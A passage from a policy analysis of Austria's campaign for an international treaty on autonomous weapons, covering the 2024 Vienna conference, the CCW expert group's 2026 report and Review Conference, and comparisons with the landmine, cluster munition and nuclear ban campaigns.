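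Austria then invited every state to a conference in Vienna, "Humanity at the Crossroads", on 29 and 30 April 2024. It drew more than 1,000 participants and 144 states. That was more states than belong to the CCW, and 48 more than attended the New York consultations a year later.

Alexander Schallenberg, then foreign minister, opened the conference by calling the present this generation's "Oppenheimer moment". J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs and later argued for international control of nuclear energy. Schallenberg meant that governments still had a little time to agree on rules before the technology spread. The comparison conveys urgency but is less helpful as a guide to arms control, because a nuclear weapon needs rare material that inspectors can track, whereas much of what makes a drone autonomous is software.

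Austria issued a chair's summary of the discussion, which described broad agreement on the two-tier approach, including a ban on weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law or are ethically unacceptable. The summary repeated Austria's main warnings and committed its supporters to work urgently for an international legal instrument. Austria sent it to the Secretary-General for the report the Assembly had requested in 2023.

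A chair's summary is the host's account of a meeting. Participants do not negotiate it line by line, so a state's presence in Vienna does not show that it agreed with the text. The conference gave states outside the CCW a large role in the debate and brought the subject considerable publicity, but it did not produce a mandate to negotiate. The resolution that followed in November 2024 provided for two days of consultations, a modest result for a meeting attended by three quarters of the world's governments.

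### The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots

The ICRC, one of Austria's two main partners outside government, lent the campaign its authority on the law of war. On 5 October 2023, less than four weeks before the First Committee voted on Austria's first resolution, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric jointly called on states to conclude negotiations on a binding instrument by 2026. They argued that clear international red lines "will benefit all States".

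The joint call let Austria say that the head of the UN and the guardian of the Geneva Conventions shared its aim. It probably also helped with governments that are wary of campaign groups. But neither Guterres nor Spoljaric could make states negotiate, and the deadline will now pass without a treaty. On 25 August 2026, with a few months left, they issued a new call, warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", as The Irish Times reported in *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

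The Stop Killer Robots coalition adds public pressure. By October 2025 it had more than 270 member organisations in over 70 countries, according to its statement *80th session of the United Nations General Assembly, First Committee* (2025). It lobbies governments, takes part in UN meetings, and publishes votes and sponsor lists, which helps campaigners hold their own governments to their positions.

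Stop Killer Robots is one of the sharpest critics of the resolutions. It called the 2024 text "extremely disappointing" and repeated the phrase in 2025, because neither resolution launched negotiations. In 2024 it argued that Israel's reported use of military AI in Gaza, and American and Russian weapons programmes, had made the matter urgent. The criticism may be useful to Austria, which can point to it when opponents describe Austrian proposals as radical. But the two do disagree about strategy. Austria has kept its resolutions mild enough for more than 150 states to support, while Stop Killer Robots would accept a smaller group if its members were ready to negotiate. In 2025 it urged states to begin at once "with all those who are willing to do so".

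## Why is there still no treaty, and could Austria go around the states that object?

There is still no treaty because the CCW decides by consensus, and the United States, Russia, India and Israel do not want to negotiate one there. Austria has helped to get around this kind of obstacle before, on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. But on autonomous weapons, it was still asking for a protocol to the CCW in autumn 2026.

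### From a mandate to an agreed text

The GGE's mandate of November 2023 was a compromise. It required the experts to formulate elements of an instrument "by consensus", along with "other possible measures". Governments that wanted a treaty could treat the result as a first draft, while opponents could treat it as a list of good practices. But any member could now veto individual sentences as well as the decision to open negotiations.

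Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, had 30 days of formal meetings, ten in each year from 2024 to 2026. At the second session of 2024 he put forward the rolling text, which he had compiled from states' proposals. He later said that it moved delegations from political positioning to legal and technical detail, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The method's weakness was that a government could accept a paragraph for a year and withdraw its agreement in the last week, because "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", as GGE on LAWS wrote at the top of the December 2025 version.

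In September 2025, 42 states tried to turn the draft into a reason to negotiate. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) had the support of 39 CCW members, Austria among them, and three observers. They considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations and said they were ready to begin. Austria signed the statement but did not draft it. Brazil did that with Ireland, Norway and Switzerland, as it explained in a paper for the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties (2025). France, Germany and Pakistan also signed. Britain, China and the four main opponents did not. Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria joined in November, which brought the total to 46, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?*

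The text lost content as the deadline approached. At consultations reported in January 2026, some participants complained that previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability had disappeared (Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*). In den Bosch told Reuters in March that states would realistically miss the UN Secretary-General's 2026 deadline for a binding instrument. He circulated a revised text in June, a draft final report in July and further suggestions in August. When the last session opened on 31 August, he reminded delegations that they had the room for only 30 more hours (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

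The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. In den Bosch called the agreed elements "a monumental result". They include:

- a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons systems;
- an affirmation that humanitarian law applies, with related prohibitions and regulations;
- a requirement of human judgement and control, with some detail on how people exercise it;
- measures to reduce risks over a weapon's life cycle, which assume that people can understand its use and likely effects;
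- measures on responsibility and accountability.

The fourth point comes close to Austria's condition that users understand what will make a weapon apply force. But In den Bosch described the prohibitions only in connection with humanitarian law. Austria's proposed ban on attacking people in ways that violate their dignity goes further than that law, so it seems to have been left out.

A week later, Austria said the level of ambition was "quite below our expectations". A few delegations had introduced changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental, and important paragraphs had been removed. Austria did not name the delegations or the paragraphs. Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text (News.at, *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht*, 2026). Austria still accepted the result because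 an agreed text gave it a basis for negotiation, and it called the common understanding "no minor feat".

The GGE also recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions" and decide by consensus how the group should continue. The second recommendation assumed that the work would stay in the same body under the same consensus rule, so the treaty's opponents entered the conference with an advantage.

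### The Review Conference of November 2026

Even finding a president for the conference was difficult. The Eastern European states gave up their right to nominate one, and the task passed to the Non-Aligned Movement, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* (2025). The report attributes the difficulty to past meetings where some states had used procedural arguments to prevent debate. Julien Thöni, a Swiss diplomat, eventually presided.

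Governments disagreed mainly about what the experts should do next. Austria had told the preparatory meeting in September that "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues" and asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that before the conference Austria joined Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in proposing that negotiations begin. France and Germany, which had said a year earlier that they were ready to negotiate, did not join the proposal.

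The United States proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). Russia had said in September that it wanted a new mandate for the GGE and that the group should remain "a forum for discussions". Britain and China did not mention a treaty. Britain wanted a mandate that built on the September result and could "command broad support", and China asked for one that all sides could accept.

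The conference opened on 16 November and ended a day late, on Saturday 21 November. Its members gave the experts until 2028 to "elaborate" a possible instrument and recommend its legal form. The first two sessions are due on 1–5 March and 30 August–3 September 2027.

The Geneva mandate goes further than Russia wanted, is faster than the American plan and does not rule out a treaty. Austria's side can argue that "elaborate" means drafting, since the General Assembly used the same verb in 2019 when it set up the committee that wrote the UN convention against cybercrime. But that committee's mandate, unlike the Geneva one, named a convention as the goal. If the experts again work by consensus, the United States or Russia can block a recommendation for a binding instrument.

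Meinl-Reisinger called the outcome disappointing and said it did not reflect the urgency of the problem. According to Al Bayan, she said Austria had fought for a stronger negotiating position and would continue its efforts. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could also be viewed pessimistically. Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, an advocacy group, thought it merely put the problem off for two years.

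### What the objecting states say

Russia repeated at the September meeting that existing law is enough and that these weapons can reduce the harm of war. It accepts that human control matters, but wants each state to choose its form and method.

Austria replied minutes later, warning of a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that could undermine international law. This is the strongest reply to Russia, because both governments say that people must control these weapons. If every state decides for itself what control means, one army may require an operator to approve each strike, another may count programming a target profile before launch as control, and both could claim to comply.

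The United States also regards existing law as sufficient, but in November, unlike Russia, it was willing to work towards a non-binding agreement. The usual argument for voluntary rules is that states can agree on them sooner and that the main producers are more likely to take part. The Geneva talks only weakly support this. In den Bosch said in March that even non-binding elements were hard to agree on, and delegations removed paragraphs from the text even though they had left its legal status open.

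For years India has called treaty negotiations premature, and it wants to keep the subject in the CCW. Austria and its partners respond that ten years of discussion is enough and that armed forces are adopting the technology quickly. Like Russia, Israel has argued that existing law is adequate and that more precise weapons can spare civilians.

Not all of these positions are outright refusals. SIPRI's *Towards multilateral policy on AWS* (2025) warned that the debate can falsely appear to be a choice between negotiating a binding instrument and not negotiating one. Kmentt likewise said that the concerns of "a few remaining countries" need attention. He expected a strong call from all the others to provide the necessary push. It did not do so in November, because the countries he called hesitant could still refuse.

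### How Austria's earlier campaigns got around a veto

In each of Austria's earlier campaigns, supporters of a ban went ahead without the consent of its opponents. They described the weapon as a humanitarian problem rather than a matter of military balance, held conferences for willing governments and collected signatures for a political commitment. They then negotiated under rules that allowed a vote.

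| Treaty | Where progress had stalled | Political commitment | Negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mines (1997) | CCW, 1996 | Brussels Declaration, 97 states, June 1997 | Oslo, September 1997 |
| Cluster munitions (2008) | CCW, 2006 | Oslo Declaration, 46 states, February 2007 | Dublin, May 2008 |
| Nuclear weapons (2017) | Conference on Disarmament and meetings on the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Humanitarian Pledge, eventually 127 states, from December 2014 | UN conference in New York, March–July 2017 |

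The landmine campaign shows most clearly how changing the negotiating rules can change the outcome. In May 1996 CCW members tightened their protocol on mines but did not ban them. That October Canada invited governments to return to Ottawa within about a year to sign a ban. Austria wrote the early drafts and hosted an expert meeting in Vienna in February 1997. In Oslo the United States asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea, but the other states refused and it did not sign. In the GGE in September 2026, by contrast, a few delegations obtained major changes in the final week because the others needed their consent.

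Norway started a separate process on cluster munitions after the CCW declined in 2006 to grant the mandate that Austria and its partners wanted. Austria was in the small group of states that steered the process, and it hosted a conference in December 2007.

The treaty banning nuclear weapons was negotiated through the General Assembly. At the end of the 2014 Vienna conference, Austria pledged to fill the legal gap on nuclear weapons, and other governments joined the pledge. In December 2016 the Assembly voted by 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to convene negotiations. In July 2017, 122 states adopted the treaty. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained.

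In two of the three campaigns, Austria also had its own ban in force before governments finished the treaty. Its ban on anti-personnel mines took effect in January 1997 and its ban on cluster munitions in January 2008. The coalition's reservations in November 2026 about acting alone on autonomous weapons therefore depart from Austrian practice.

The autonomous weapons campaign has followed some of the same steps, with a humanitarian argument, regional meetings and the 2024 Vienna conference. The joint statement of 2025 resembles the earlier commitments, and by that November it had 46 supporters, as many as the Oslo Declaration on cluster munitions. But in Oslo, states promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008, whatever happened in the CCW. The states supporting the 2025 statement set no date and asked for negotiations within the CCW. France, Germany and Pakistan might not follow Austria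 outside it. France and Germany joined the mine and cluster munition treaties but not the nuclear ban, and Pakistan has joined none of the three.

### Does the comparison hold?

An army can count, store and destroy landmines and cluster bombs, but autonomy is partly a matter of software. Two drones can carry the same camera, processor and explosive, yet only one might need an operator's approval before it attacks. A software update could remove that requirement the day after an inspector examined the drone and found nothing illegal. Kmentt said in 2024 that classical arms control does not fit this technology, and in his 2026 speech he pointed out that many of the components have both civilian and military uses.

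That objection is serious for a treaty that counts or confiscates equipment, but less so for the one Austria proposes. The proposed rules mostly concern what people must know and limit before an attack, and humanitarian law already has many rules that nobody can check in advance. States banned blinding laser weapons in a 1995 CCW protocol without setting up inspections. A government could still cheat, and its own armed forces would hold the records of what its drones did. Austria would have to rely on military training, procurement reviews and investigations after attacks, which work best in countries that already take the law seriously.

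Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) says autonomous weapons are already on the battlefield, "for example in Ukraine". An Associated Press story carried by ABC News attributed such reports to activists and said that use was not yet widespread. Existing use does not rule out a ban, since armies had laid millions of landmines before the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. The greater difference from landmines is in the balance of harm and military value. Campaigners could show governments thousands of people whom mines had maimed long after wars ended, and many officers doubted that mines were worth using. There is much less evidence so far that autonomous weapons have harmed civilians, and their military value is probably rising, especially where jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot.

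A treaty without the main producers can still influence them. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all stayed out of the landmine treaty, yet the number of countries producing anti-personnel mines fell from more than 50 to around a dozen, and legal trade in them almost ended. The nuclear ban has had much less influence on nuclear-armed states, none of which has joined. Vindobona reported that Meinl-Reisinger marked the fifth anniversary of the ban's entry into force in January 2026 by warning that nuclear weapons "endanger our existence". Mines were easy to give up and stigmatise, while nuclear powers regard their arsenals as essential to their survival. Autonomous weapons probably lie somewhere between the two. A ban on targeting people might acquire a stigma like that of mines, but limits on drones that attack tanks would be much harder to establish without the states that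 build those drones.

The landmine treaty shows the risk of going ahead without Russia. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland began to withdraw in 2025, citing the threat from Russia, which had never joined and so was not bound by its ban. Austria said that year that it was "deeply concerned" about withdrawals from humanitarian disarmament treaties. If Russia stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, its neighbours would face the same problem from the start, and some would presumably never sign.

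About 160 states remain in the landmine treaty, so the withdrawals do not show that it failed. The states that left had to announce their decision, explain it to every other member and wait six months. A state that is at war when the six months end must stay in until the war is over. A government can drop a voluntary guideline without any of these steps. The withdrawals suggest that a ban cannot guarantee restraint in a crisis, but they are weaker evidence that binding rules are no stronger than voluntary ones.

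### Outside the CCW, or by majority within it

Austria's official requests in autumn 2026 were all for action through the CCW in Geneva. In September it asked for a protocol, and in November it asked for negotiations. The parliamentary motion of 30 November, as APA-OTS reported it, refers to the UN in general, which would fit talks in Geneva or New York. It does not instruct the foreign minister to leave the CCW.

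CCW members can also call negotiations without unanimous consent. Under Article 8 of the convention, a majority can require a conference on a new protocol, to which all states are invited. Stop Killer Robots pointed this out before the Review Conference. The CCW has 128 members, so a majority is 65. The coalition counted 98 supporters of a binding instrument midway through the Review Conference, so Austria might reach a majority if about two thirds of them are CCW members and would sign a formal request.

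Article 8 offers a reliable way to start negotiations, but states might not be able to finish them. It requires them to adopt a new protocol "in the same manner" as the convention itself, which they adopted by consensus in 1980. Opponents would insist on consensus again, and supporters would have to persuade the conference that it could vote.

A General Assembly conference would avoid that problem and include the countries outside the CCW. It could restore paragraphs that a few delegations removed in September, and perhaps adopt the ban on targeting people that the ICRC wants. But at least some major military powers would not take part. Russia has said that discussing the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive, and a rival process would give it a reason to stop cooperating in Geneva. Austria would also need partners to pay for conferences, draft the text and persuade hesitant governments.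 Canada and Norway did much of this work in the 1990s and 2000s, and no similarly influential state has yet offered to do it for autonomous weapons outside the CCW.

The November decision also makes it harder to choose when to leave the CCW. When the CCW failed to produce a ban in 1996 and a mandate in 2006, supporters had a clear reason to go elsewhere. This time its members have authorised work on an instrument, and a government that left before 2028 would have to explain why it did not wait for the result. But waiting two more years would give armies time to buy weapons that they would have to give up under a later treaty. Austria could use the time to collect signatures for a pledge to negotiate elsewhere if the experts do not recommend a binding instrument in 2028. Such a pledge would leave the Geneva talks intact while putting more pressure on the states that object there. It is the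 step from the earlier campaigns that has not yet been taken.
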